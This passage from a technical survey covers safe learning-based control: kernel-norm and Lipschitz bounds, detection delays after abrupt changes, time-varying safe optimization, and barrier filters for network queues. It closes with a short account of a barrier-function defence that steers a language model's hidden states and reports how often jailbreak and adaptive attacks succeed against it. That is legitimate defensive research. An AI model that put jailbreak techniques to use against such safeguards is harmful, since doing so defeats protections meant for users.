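Fiedler and colleagues also reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the kernel norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a number. For the common kernels, the norm is a kind of energy, calculated by splitting the function into waves and adding up their strengths, with short waves weighted much more heavily than long ones.

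The cart's kernel from earlier has a length scale of 0.2. Under this kernel, a ripple in d with a wavelength of 0.2 has about 1,600 times the norm of a ripple of the same height with a wavelength of 0.4. An engineer may well know how strong a disturbance can get, but rarely knows the wavelength of its ripples to within a factor of two.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, repeated the criticism for control engineers. They accept that the unknown function usually has some finite norm, but object that the algorithm needs the actual number to run. Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*, also say that finding a reliable bound that is not overly cautious is an open problem. Their proof requires such a bound, so they assume they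 have one.

### Why measurements give only a lower bound

Suppose the readings have no noise. Many functions pass through all of them, and one of these has the smallest norm. The true function also passes through all of them, so its norm can't be smaller. For readings y at states with kernel matrix K, this gives

true norm ≥ √(yᵀK⁻¹y).

On the cart, a reading of d = 0.3 at position 0.5 means that the norm is at least 0.6. A second reading of 0.3 at position 0.6 would raise this minimum only to 0.62, but a reading of 0 there would raise it to 1.28. A designer who had assumed after the first reading that the norm was at most 1 would then have been wrong.

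More readings can raise the lower bound but can't give an upper bound, because the true function can always have a spike between two readings. Jang and colleagues suggest multiplying the lower bound by a safety factor, but the result can still be too low. If every reading so far is 0, the lower bound is 0, and so is any multiple of it.

Noise makes even the lower bound unreliable. If the true d is 0 everywhere, and two readings taken at points 0.01 apart are off by 0.1 in opposite directions, the smoothest curve through them has a norm of 8, while the true norm is 0.

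### Estimating the norm with random functions

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the guess with a statistical estimate. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that all fit the readings to within the noise. Each is a sum of hundreds of kernel bumps, most with random positions and heights, so the functions differ widely where there are no data. The algorithm computes the norm of each function, discards a fixed number of the largest norms (just under 80 with the paper's settings), and uses the largest remaining one as the bound. A neural network trained on artificial examples sets a minimum for this bound.

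They prove, with 99% confidence, that this bound is at least as large as the true norm with probability 90%. The Gaussian-process interval has its own 1% chance of failure, so the guarantee for a whole run is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. That is low for a machine that could injure someone. The same 1,000 random functions could support 99% instead of 90%, but the algorithm could then discard far fewer of them, and the bound would be larger.

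The proof assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions, which cannot be checked on the machine. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody has access to "nature's probability space", and that their method therefore puts a prior on the unknown function. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), which presents a forerunner of the method, instead assumed that the random functions have on average at least as large a norm as the true one, which cannot be checked on the machine either.

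In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for only two. But the test functions were random sums of kernel functions, so the test mostly confirms the calculation and gives little evidence about machines whose unknown dynamics look nothing like such sums.

The new algorithm tuned two gains of a controller that balances a real pendulum, and all 30 trials were safe. In a simulation with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it used a bound of 1. When it used a bound of 25, it did not find the best setting in the available trials. The new algorithm found the best setting safely.

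Tokmak and colleagues also compute separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried, because the roughest part of the function often lies among the unsafe settings. Their example is a system that multiplies its state by a number a at every step. If the state starts at 1, then after 100,000 steps it is about 0.00005 for a = 0.9999 and about 22,000 for a = 1.0001, so a tiny change in a has a large effect at the edge of stability. Local norms let the algorithm explore faster where the function is smoother, but the statistical assumption must then hold in every region, including the one that contains the edge.

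### Estimating the norm on finer and finer grids

A method from May 2026 makes no assumption about random draws. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, evaluate the function on a series of ever finer grids and compute the norm of the smoothest curve through each. These norms rise toward the true one. If the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the remaining gap shrinks like a power of the grid spacing Δ, so they can fit

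squared norm of the curve ≈ c − c′Δᵇ

and read off c as an estimate of the true squared norm. Suppose the squared norm is 18.2, 19.2 and 19.7 on three grids, each twice as fine as the one before. The increases are halving, so the limit is 20.2. A second version of the method adds up a bound on all the increases still to come, and so aims slightly too high on purpose.

The results are very accurate. For a sine wave with a true norm of 4.49880, the two versions gave 4.49859 and 4.49873. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second version always came out above the true norm, but here it was slightly below, which confirms that the method produces an estimate and not a proven bound. They call the method heuristic to some extent, because the theorem describes the limit of infinitely fine grids and a computer has to stop at a finite one.

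The conditions are hard to meet on a running machine. The readings must be free of noise, and every point on the grid must be safe to visit. The theory covers kernels of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn family, but not the squared exponential kernel that many filters use. The tests used up to 513 grid points in one dimension and 81 × 81, or 6,561, in two. The state of Wang and colleagues' model car has five numbers, so a grid with 81 values for each would have about 3.5 billion points.

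The method suits functions that already exist as computer programs. Wenzel and colleagues applied it to a chemical reactor controller that computes its commands too slowly for real-time use. An engineer can replace such a controller with a fast approximation if the error stays below a known limit. Evaluating the controller on a grid is safe because it doesn't require running the reactor. Wenzel's group estimated the norm at about 46. With that estimate, the error bound for an approximation built from 50 points held at all 10,000 points they checked.

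### Better treatment of noise still needs the norm

Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, relax a different assumption. The usual probabilistic formulas for β require extreme noise to be about as rare as under a normal distribution. The new bounds also cover noise with more frequent outliers, noise of which only the variance is known, and noise that is correlated from one reading to the next. They split the margin into two terms:

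margin = B × (uncertainty from missing data) + (uncertainty from noise)

The second term does not involve the norm, but the first is still proportional to the norm bound B, which Teutsch and colleagues assume is known.

Their own control experiment shows how easily this number can be wrong. They set B = 1 for the unknown part, exp(−x²) sin(10x), which equals 0.976 at x = 0.157 and −0.976 at x = −0.157. These two states are so far apart under their kernel that the lower bound from the previous sub-section is the square root of the sum of the two squared values, or 1.38. Summing over the function's frequency components gives a norm of about 2.4. Both figures exceed B, so the guarantee did not apply in the experiment, even though they knew the formula for the "unknown" function.

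The experiment would not have exposed the mistake. It measured how often the controller could find a command that passed the safety test, and at what cost. A bound that is too low improves both figures. Every method used the same B, so their ranking may still be right.

### Using only a limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy is to drop the norm from the safety test. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, still uses a Gaussian process to choose the most promising setting, but a much simpler rule decides which settings are safe. If a trial at x returned the score y, the noise never exceeds E, and the true score has Lipschitz constant L, then the true score at x′ is at least

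y − E − L‖x − x′‖.

The algorithm may try a setting x′ if the lower bound on its true score is zero or above. Suppose the smoothness bound L is 2, the noise is at most 0.05, and a trial returned a score of 0.5. A setting 0.2 away then has a true score of at least 0.5 − 0.05 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.05, so it is safe.

This guarantee holds with certainty and does not depend on β, the kernel or its length scale, so the user can adjust all three during the run. In the table above, the algorithm had no unsafe runs, almost always started, and found the best settings. There is no proof that it will always explore well, though it did in these tests. A variant that does not need a grid also ran on test functions with up to ten parameters.

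However, the algorithm had the right constant, because Fiedler and colleagues computed the steepest slope of each test function from the function itself and added 10%. They tested wrong kernels and length scales, which can't affect this algorithm's safety, but not a wrong L. If the true constant in the example is 3, the setting that the rule certified at 0.05 may have a score of 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.6 = −0.15.

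In *PACSBO*, Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown too. Again, data give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, since the function may be steeper somewhere than it is between any two readings. Improving the estimate requires more trials, which must already be safe.

Still, a limit on the slope is a weaker assumption than a bound on the kernel norm. With a squared exponential kernel of size s and length scale ℓ, a norm bound B implies that the slope is at most Bs/ℓ, which is 2.5 for the cart with B = 1. A slope limit does not imply a norm bound, because a function with a sharp bend can have a gentle slope everywhere and an infinite norm. Engineers can also discuss a slope in physical units, which they can't do with a kernel norm.

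The drawback is that the rule extracts very little information from the data. After a thousand readings of a function that looks flat, a Gaussian process predicts, with a small margin, that the function stays flat a short way beyond them. But the Lipschitz rule always assumes that the function starts to fall at the steepest permitted rate right after the last reading. This can make a barrier filter extremely cautious, as it did the Lipschitz version of Pan and colleagues' filter.

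### What a threshold does to both bounds

A step, like the one on the cart's track, has an infinite norm under every continuous kernel, so no choice of B can be correct. Replacing the step with a continuous curve doesn't help, because any such curve is off by at least half the step's height somewhere near the jump.

Even a corner can make a function's norm infinite if the kernel is smooth enough. Wenzel and colleagues tested |x|, which has a corner at zero. Its norm is 1.53 under the roughest of their three kernels and infinite under the other two.

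They point out that a function outside the kernel's space can be detected because the norms of the fitted curves keep growing as the grid gets finer. Under their roughest kernel, a step makes the norm grow by about 41% each time the spacing halves. But a steep continuous rise produces the same growth until the grid spacing is smaller than the width of the rise, so a grid with points every centimetre can't distinguish a step from a rise one millimetre wide. Detection also requires readings from both sides of the threshold, and on a real machine the far side may be dangerous.

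A step has no Lipschitz constant either. If the score changes by 1 across a gap of 0.01, the constant is at least 100. The trial that returned 0.5 then certifies settings only up to 0.45/100 = 0.0045 away, compared with 0.225 for a constant of 2. Covering the same stretch takes 50 times as many trials. With two adjustable numbers it takes about 2,500 times as many, and with five about 300 million times as many, so the algorithm can certify almost nothing beyond the settings it has already tried.

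A threshold that the designer does not expect is more dangerous. Suppose the score is 0.5 everywhere before the threshold and −0.5 beyond it. Readings on the near side differ only by noise, so the measured slope is close to zero and a constant of 2 seems more than large enough. After a trial 0.05 short of the threshold, the rule certifies every setting within 0.225 of that trial, including the first 0.175 beyond the threshold, where every setting is unsafe. A Gaussian process fitted to the same readings would also predict a score near 0.5 just past the threshold, with a narrow interval.

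If the designer knows where the threshold is, each side can have its own finite bound, as in Aali and Liu's filter.

### When physics or a simulator does supply a bound

Fiedler and colleagues (2025) say that a Lipschitz constant can come from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and that engineers have to judge this case by case.

Sometimes the physics is simple enough to calculate a bound in advance. A car's resistance at speed v is f₀ + f₁v + f₂v², which has a slope of f₁ + 2f₂v. With the coefficients of Kamaldar's simulated car and a top speed of 35 m/s, the slope is at most 356 newtons per m/s. For a car of 1,650 kg, the deceleration from drag therefore changes by at most about 0.22 m/s² for each m/s of speed. But when the engineer knows the formula, an adaptive filter will make better use of the data.

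A slope limit is most useful when a force's physical limits are known but its formula is not. For example, the manufacturer of a rubber buffer may guarantee a maximum stiffness without publishing the whole force curve. That maximum is a Lipschitz constant for the force as a function of position. The force has a kink where contact begins, so its norm under a squared exponential kernel is infinite, but the slope limit still holds there.

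A simulator is safe to run anywhere and has no sensor noise, so an engineer can measure slopes on a fine grid, or use Wenzel and colleagues' method if the state has only one or two dimensions. The resulting constant describes the simulator. To use it on the real machine, the engineer must assume that the machine is no rougher than the simulation, usually with some margin added. The engineer can at least examine this assumption by listing what the simulator leaves out. If the simulator leaves out ice, for example, the constant will be far too small at the edge of an icy patch. A limit on the slope from place to place also does not restrict how fast the dynamics can change over time.

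An engineer can also know from physics that no useful constant exists. In the standard model of dry friction, the force reverses direction as soon as the motion does, so it jumps at zero speed. The engineer knows where this jump is and can treat the two directions of motion separately. Friction changes just as abruptly at the edge of an icy patch, but the position of that edge is usually unknown until the car reaches it.

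## Can a learning filter stay safe between an abrupt change and its detection?

Suppose two identical carts make the same run. On one track d stays at 0, while on the other someone tips the track after ten seconds and d jumps to 0.3. Until then both carts have recorded the same measurements, so the same filter sends them the same command. That command is already in force when the track tips, and it has to be safe for both carts. A better learning method wouldn't help, because the data from the two runs are still identical.

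Until new measurements reveal the change and the filter responds, the cart's safety depends on the margin it already had. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) call the search for advance guarantees under arbitrary changes ill-posed in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*. An advance guarantee therefore has to assume some limit on the change.

The argument doesn't apply to changes that give a measurable warning. For example, a car with a rain sensor can slow down before the road is wet.

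### The margin that a delay requires

Suppose the filter knows d exactly and keeps a margin m, so it allows u ≤ α(1 − x) − d − m. A cart that pushes to the limit comes to rest where h = m/α. Now d jumps by J, and the filter takes a time τ to correct its estimate. During the delay,

dh/dt = −αh + m − J.

Starting from h = m/α, the solution is

h(t) = [m − J(1 − e^(−αt))]/α.

The cart is still behind the line at time τ only if

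m ≥ J(1 − e^(−ατ)).

For J = 0.3 and α = 1 this gives:

| Delay τ | Margin needed | Cart rests at, before the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 s | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 s | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 3 s | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| never corrected | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The required margin is roughly αJτ for short delays and approaches J for long ones, which is the margin needed by a filter that never corrects its estimate. The margin is proportional to J at any delay, so no margin is enough if J is unbounded.

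The calculation assumes that the estimate is exact before the jump and fully corrected as soon as the delay ends. If the old estimate could be too low by 0.05, the margin has to be 0.05 larger. If the filter corrects part of the error earlier, a smaller margin is enough.

It also assumes a single jump. With a half-second delay and a margin of 0.12, the cart is right at the line when the correction comes and then needs time to back away. If d jumps by another 0.3 one second later, the cart crosses the line by about 0.03. Holzapfel and colleagues therefore assume a minimum time between changes, called a dwell time.

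A delayed motor response increases the risk. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) studies machines that carry out each command late, so the filter has no influence until the commands already sent have been carried out. Without this delay, the ordinary filter at least slows the cart as it nears the line. If the motor responds half a second late, the cart drifts at the full 0.3 and covers 0.15 before even an instant detection could have any effect.

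The delays of real learning filters vary widely. The look-back filter that AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated drops the last of its old measurements 0.1 seconds after a jump. On the drone that Pan and colleagues flew, the neural network's predictions did not closely match the measured force until about 35 seconds into the run. The network was learning initially, not recovering from a jump, but a delay that long after a jump would need a margin nearly as large as J.

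### How soon a filter can detect a jump

A detector that reacts to every odd reading will raise many false alarms, and one that waits for more evidence will be late. *RoS-Guard* (2025), a method for detecting changes in uncertain systems, uses the standard criterion from 1971: make the worst-case average delay as short as possible while keeping false alarms at least a chosen time apart on average. The classical result, which *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies to finance, is that even the best rule needs on average about

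ln(F) / (J²/(2σ²))

readings. Here F is the average number of readings between false alarms and σ is the noise in each reading. The denominator is the information that one reading gives about the jump.

For the cart, take 100 readings of d per second, noise of 0.1 and one false alarm per million readings, or about one every three hours. Putting the resulting delay into the margin formula with α = 1 gives:

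| Jump J | Readings needed | Delay | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 307 | 3.1 s | 0.029 |
| 0.05 | 111 | 1.1 s | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 0.28 s | 0.024 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.03 s | 0.009 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 s | 0.10 |

Among moderate jumps, one of about 0.05 requires the largest margin, because smaller jumps do less harm and larger ones are detected sooner. The required margin grows again for very large jumps, because the detector needs at least one reading to detect any jump.

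These margins are optimistic. The delays are averages, so many jumps will take longer to detect, and the best rule requires knowing the size of the jump in advance. After detection, the filter must also estimate the new d. Sampling twice as often halves the delay if each reading is as accurate as before and its noise is independent. A detector that uses only the cart's position would be slower, because a controller that holds the cart in place also hides the change.

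*Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees* (Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas, 2022) considers an abrupt change caused by an attacker who takes over some of a machine's motors. A detector compares the last two values of the barrier function and raises an alarm if the machine is approaching the edge of the safe set too fast for its distance from it. The motors that the attacker cannot reach then take over. The check begins some distance inside the edge, because if it began at the edge, any delay in the response would break safety. This distance serves the same purpose as the cart's margin.

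The detector provably never misses an attack that could push the machine out of the safe set, although it may raise false alarms. The proof assumes that the barrier's rate of change itself changes at a limited speed. An abrupt attack can violate this assumption when it starts. If the cart's speed jumps from 0 to 0.3 halfway between two measurements, the detector computes a speed of 0.15. The alarm can therefore be late by up to one measurement interval, and the inner distance has to cover that delay too.

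### Why a Gaussian process becomes more certain after a jump

The variance of a Gaussian process with fixed settings does not depend on the measured values, as *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes* (2018) also points out. In the earlier example, the cart took 100 readings of 0 and then ten of 0.3, which moved its estimate only to 0.03. The ten new readings were each three noise standard deviations from the old estimate, but they reduced the estimate's standard deviation from 0.0100 to 0.0095, exactly as ten more readings of 0 would have.

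After N readings in total, the error is about 30/N and a margin of two standard deviations is about 0.2/√N. The margin covers the error again only when N reaches 22,500. At 100 readings per second, that takes almost four minutes.

In *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014) propose a model whose uncertainty does depend on the measured values. In effect, it multiplies the Gaussian-process variance by a factor that grows when the readings fit badly. They recommend it for cases where the covariance structure changes. For the cart, with ordinary noise added to the readings, the factor is about 1.7, which raises the standard deviation from 0.0095 to about 0.012. The error is 0.27, more than 20 times the raised standard deviation. All the readings share one factor, so the hundred that fit well outweigh the ten that don't. Refitting the noise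 level to all 110 readings gives nearly the same result.

A more direct remedy is to add time as an input alongside position. The kernel then gives less weight to old readings, as it does to distant ones, so the uncertainty grows again as the data age.

### A known limit on change per step

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) combines a spatio-temporal kernel with an explicit limit on change. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, is a version of SafeOpt for machines that change while the engineer is tuning them. It assumes that no setting's safety score changes by more than a known amount, L, from one step to the next. L may be different at each step.

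At each step the algorithm widens the old interval for every score by L on both sides, since the score may have moved that far. It then intersects the result with the interval from the updated Gaussian process. A setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x that was safe at the previous step satisfies

(lower end of the interval at x) − Lₓ‖x − x′‖ − L ≥ 0,

where Lₓ is the Lipschitz constant from one setting to another. SafeOpt without the last term never has a reason to give up a setting as the machine changes, whereas the safe set of TVSafeOpt can shrink.

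Li and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the set is safe at every step. The proof assumes the two limits on change and the kernel-norm bound of ordinary SafeOpt, applied to a function of both setting and time.

In the first test of TVSafeOpt, the true safe region was a disc of radius 1 that moved one unit away and back every 50 steps, so the starting point was unsafe part of the time. At the three moments shown, the set TVSafeOpt computed lay inside the disc, while SafeOpt's set included unsafe settings. TVSafeOpt also found better settings, and its total shortfall from the best possible score was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's.

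The second test simulated a gas station with three compressors, in which demand, pressure conditions and wear changed over time. TVSafeOpt had 73.9% fewer unsafe settings in its set than SafeOpt, but it covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and its total shortfall was 74.9% higher. Its set still contained some unsafe settings, although Li and colleagues write that the case study confirms that the algorithm ensures safety.

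The tests probably did not use L, since the published settings for both include the kernel's length scales in time but no value of L. Li and colleagues say that such constants are hard to estimate in practice, and they give a variant that omits them and relies on the kernel alone. If the tests did omit L, their results provide little evidence about the proven version. For the moving disc, a correct L would reach almost 0.4 at the fastest point of the motion. Subtracting it would remove more than a third of the true safe region, even with perfect measurements.

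That limit covers smooth motion, but a rare jump needs a much larger one. Suppose the best setting has a score of 0.5, and a fault that may happen once in several years could lower scores by up to 0.6. If the engineer knew when the fault would occur, they could raise L for that step only. Otherwise L has to be 0.6 at every step, so the first update removes every setting and the algorithm stops, perhaps years before the fault.

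If the fault would lower every score by 0.6, the set should be empty, because no setting would survive the fault. But L is one number for all settings, so the set is also empty when some cautious setting would lose only 0.1.

*Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) adds time to a Gaussian process to predict, one step ahead, how other machines' adjustments will affect each machine's score. Such extrapolation can follow a trend, but it cannot anticipate a sudden fault, because the measurements before the fault contain no trend toward it.

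### Falling back on a cautious controller

Holzapfel and colleagues use the kind of cautious setting that a single L cannot allow for. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt, runs SafeOpt as usual and compares each new score with the predicted one. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the algorithm discards the old data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again from there.

The safety proof assumes that the backup works in every mode the machine can enter, that the test detects every change that matters, and that the setting in use when a change happens does not cause a failure at the first trial afterwards. The last assumption replaces a safety margin, so the proof assumes that the machine survives the delay before detection and does not show it.

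The threshold is hard to choose. The theoretical threshold rises with time, because the chance of a false alarm has to stay small over the whole run. For the cart after 100 readings, with a 5% failure probability and the usual constants, it would be about 0.57, so a jump of 0.3 would normally go undetected. Holzapfel and colleagues scaled the formula down to avoid missing changes late in a run. Their scaling would lower the cart's threshold to about 0.17, which would catch most jumps of 0.3, but noise alone would exceed it at about one reading in ten.

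Event-Triggered SafeOpt was tested on a small quadcopter whose attitude controller was weakened partway through, which has the same effect as giving the controller a wrong moment of inertia. In simulation, the quadcopter crashed in all 50 runs using SafeOpt with no limit on exploration. It never crashed using Event-Triggered SafeOpt or a version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring before the change. On the real quadcopter, with a larger change, each version of SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs and Event-Triggered SafeOpt in none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simulation is better evidence, although the simulated quadcopter always survived the first trials after the change, as the proof requires.

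Li and colleagues object that the test may not trigger reliably while a change is under way. Their method doesn't need to detect changes, but it has to allow for the worst change at every step.

### Margins that react, and margins that anticipate

Some recent methods change the margin during the run. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) makes it proportional to surprise, a measure of how improbable the latest observation was under the current model. The margin therefore grows only after an observation has shown the change. To cover the interval before that, the proof assumes a limit on the one-step prediction error, which is a limit on J in another form.

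In the paper's description, large surprises should speed up learning, but its theorem on bounded changes to the model requires a learning step that shrinks as surprise grows.

In a simulation where the dynamics switched abruptly at step 300, the state stayed within its limits of −3 and 3. But the controller was following a wave of height 1, so the system had plenty of room before the switch. The test therefore gives little evidence about a machine working close to its limits.

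*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a method that tries to act before the change. It forecasts how far conditions will shift over the next few steps and restricts the permitted actions if the forecast exceeds the largest shifts from which the controller recovered safely in training. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) similarly compares the speed of adaptation that a change requires with the speed the controller can achieve.

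Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness changed. In the 1,000 steps after a change, the car was unsafe 6.9% of the time with the ordinary controller and 4.4% with the full method.

This improvement does not show that the method protects the car just after a jump. The traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so each window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 switches. The ordinary controller was unsafe 7.0% of the time between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a switch, almost the same as in the first 1,000 steps. These averages cannot separate any dangerous period after a switch from the rest of the run. Because the chance of a switch is the same at every step, switches also come without warning, so a forecast can at best account for how often they happen.

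### What limits the jump, and which failures show

The adaptive filters assume a known range for the constants, which limits J from the start. If the cart's d lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and is now 0.3, d can rise by at most 0.2. With a delay of half a second, a margin of 0.08 covers that rise, so the cart can work at 0.92 instead of the 0.80 that a fixed worst-case margin allows. This requires the filter to keep the original range for limiting jumps and use the data only for its current estimate. Set-membership filters instead narrow the range as data come in.

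*Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) computes its margin from a known bound on the initial error and updates it during the run. In the simulation, a controller without the margin left the safe set after 4.54 seconds. The one with it stayed inside and ended almost exactly where a controller that knew the parameters did. The theory assumes that the parameters stay constant. A later jump would amount to a new initial error, which the bound does not include.

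If readings are off by at most 0.05 and a set-membership interval becomes wrong without becoming empty, the true d is at most 0.10 above the top of the interval. A larger jump would leave no value that fits the next reading. An extra margin of 0.10 therefore covers every change that remains undetected after a reading. Larger changes empty the set at the first reading, and for that case the filter needs a backup controller and enough margin to stay safe until that reading arrives.

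A kernel-norm bound also limits J. On the cart, it keeps d between −0.5 and 0.5 before and after the change, so J is at most 1. But the theorem covers only one fixed function, so the designer has to add a separate test that compares new readings with predictions, as Holzapfel and colleagues do.

In a model bank, the most pessimistic model sets the limit. If d jumps beyond that limit, every model fits badly. The look-back filter would not detect this, because it compares each model's score only with the best score in the bank. It could easily also check whether the best score is too high. The conformal method assumes no limit on J, and its margin grows only after large errors have entered its list.

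Physics limits how large some changes can be. A drone that drops its parcel cannot lose more than the parcel's weight, and the attacker in the work by Garg and colleagues can command only what the motors can do. For a gust of wind, the engineer must instead use records of past gusts to decide how much stronger the next one could be.

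## Do software environments satisfy the assumptions?

Physics limits how quickly a car can slow down, but not how much a program's behaviour can change from one moment to the next. When a controller manages servers, files or accounts, most states have no natural distance between them, and an update can suddenly change how the environment behaves.

A computer stores a file's permissions as bits, one of which determines whether a program may write to the file. If that bit changes from 0 to 1, later attempts to overwrite the file succeed instead of failing, and there is no state in between. An engineer could still define a distance between states, such as the number of bits that differ. Any bounded function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, because different states are at least 1 apart. But if changing one bit can raise a command's risk from 0 to 1, the constant is 1, and measuring the risk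 in one state doesn't narrow the range of possible risks in a state one bit away.

The file system's state also has no derivative, because there are no states between one command and the next. This is easy to fix with the discrete-step version of the barrier test, which AL-Sunni and colleagues used for their drone. But the discrete test still needs a bound on the error in the predicted next state, which smoothness was supposed to provide.

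### The PHP fixes of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. On their news page, *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026), they urged all users to update immediately.

One flaw appears when PHP runs out of memory while handling a request. PHP may then stop before it finishes preparing its internal data, and the clean-up code may treat the unfinished data as valid. Memory use can rise gradually, but the behaviour changes completely at the limit. Requests that stay below the limit give no information about what happens there.

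The other flaw lets data from one request survive after PHP has released the memory that held it. A later request to the same worker process may then use the stale data. Two identical requests can therefore have different results, depending on what the process handled before.

Both flaws were in the code before anyone reported them, so they were thresholds in the terms used here. The update was a regime change, because the same request could get a different response after it. The traffic also changed. Alspach (2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*) reports that details leaked before the planned disclosure and that researchers saw attempted attacks on the day of the release. Amazon had recorded an attempt four days earlier (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*). In November the developers fixed seven more critical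 flaws, including one that the October fix had not fully closed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

No rate of change measured in September would have bounded these changes. However, the developers had announced the date and time of the October release, so operators had advance warning, which drone pilots rarely get before a gust.

### Queues, load and latency

Some quantities in computing behave more like positions and speeds. Engineers already measure the number of requests waiting at a server, the load on a processor and the time a user waits, and these often change gradually. In a thesis on applications built from many small cooperating services, Chen describes workloads that follow a daily cycle but also come in bursts.

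Even a smooth quantity can be too steep for a single Lipschitz constant. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ and the server can handle μ per second. The average time a request spends there is 1/(μ − λ). With μ = 100:

| Requests per second | Average time | Increase for each extra request per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 s | 0.0004 s |
| 90 | 0.1 s | 0.01 s |
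| 99 | 1 s | 1 s |

The slope at 99 requests per second is 2,500 times the slope at 50, and it grows without bound as the load approaches 100. If the engineer turns away requests above 90 per second, the slope stays at or below 0.01, and a filter can use that bound.

A short overload can also leave a server inefficient long after the extra load has gone. *KAIROS* (2026) describes this problem in servers that run AI agents and keep each agent's accumulated text in memory. When memory fills up, the server slows down, more requests pile up and memory fills further. The paper's system avoids this by limiting the total amount of text in memory.

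Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, apply a barrier test to the queues in a network switch or router. A separate controller, which may be a learned one, proposes how much data to send from each queue in the next step. The filter changes the proposal as little as possible while keeping every queue below a cap. Its condition is

data removed ≥ current queue + largest possible arrivals − cap.

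Suppose the cap is 100 packets, 70 are waiting and at most 50 can arrive during the step. The filter must then remove at least 20, by sending or dropping them. If the hardware delivers only 80% of the target sending rate, the filter must set a target of 25 packets for the step to send 20.

The test doesn't require smoothness. The queue's arithmetic is known exactly, so the main unknown is the traffic, and Bilal and colleagues assume a limit on how much can arrive in each step. They also assume a valid upper bound on the current queue and a minimum share of the target rate that the hardware will deliver. If 90 packets arrive instead of 50, the queue reaches 140. The system reports that the traffic exceeded the assumed limit, but only after the queue is over the cap.

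An engineer can make the assumption about traffic true by putting a rate limiter in front of the queue to reject anything above the agreed amount. No one can limit a physical disturbance such as wind this way. Where no such agreement exists, Bilal and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from recent traffic, for example as the 99th percentile plus a margin. Without the margin, even steady traffic would exceed that limit in about one step in a hundred, or about ten times a second with their one-millisecond steps. A sudden surge can exceed it by any amount.

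Another advantage of queues over cars is that the filter can drop packets. If it may drop as many as necessary, some command always keeps every queue below its cap. If the operator restricts dropping, there may be no command that passes the test. The filter then chooses a command by balancing how far it falls short of the test against how close it stays to the proposal, and reports the shortfall.

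In simulation, the filter had little effect on reasonable controllers. With a hostile controller designed to starve some queues, the filter greatly reduced the longest delays and restored the flow of data. Checking 64 queues took about 0.04 milliseconds. All the tests ran in a Python program that did not model how a real operating system schedules packets, so they did not test whether actual equipment meets the assumed minimum sending rate.

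*Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions* (Dinh, Quang and Leguay, 2024) combines barrier functions with reinforcement learning to spread traffic over a network. *SafeSlice* (2025) addresses a similar problem, dividing a mobile network's capacity among services. It has no barrier function, but it learns the unknown part of the problem by training a model to predict the delay that each division would cause. A barrier-function filter that used this model to guarantee a maximum delay would also need a bound on the model's prediction error. That bound is hardest to find near full load, where delay rises fastest as load increases.

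### Steering the text of a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Tokens have no natural distance between them, but for each one the model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers for which distances and slopes can be calculated. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to separate the hidden states of harmful and harmless responses, and uses the classifier's score as the barrier function. When a hidden state falls on the harmful side, the method moves it toward the safe side by the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. On one model, Ministral-8B, this cut the success rate of nine kinds of attack from 51% to 0.8%. Attacks designed against the defended model still succeeded 20% of the time, down from 74%.

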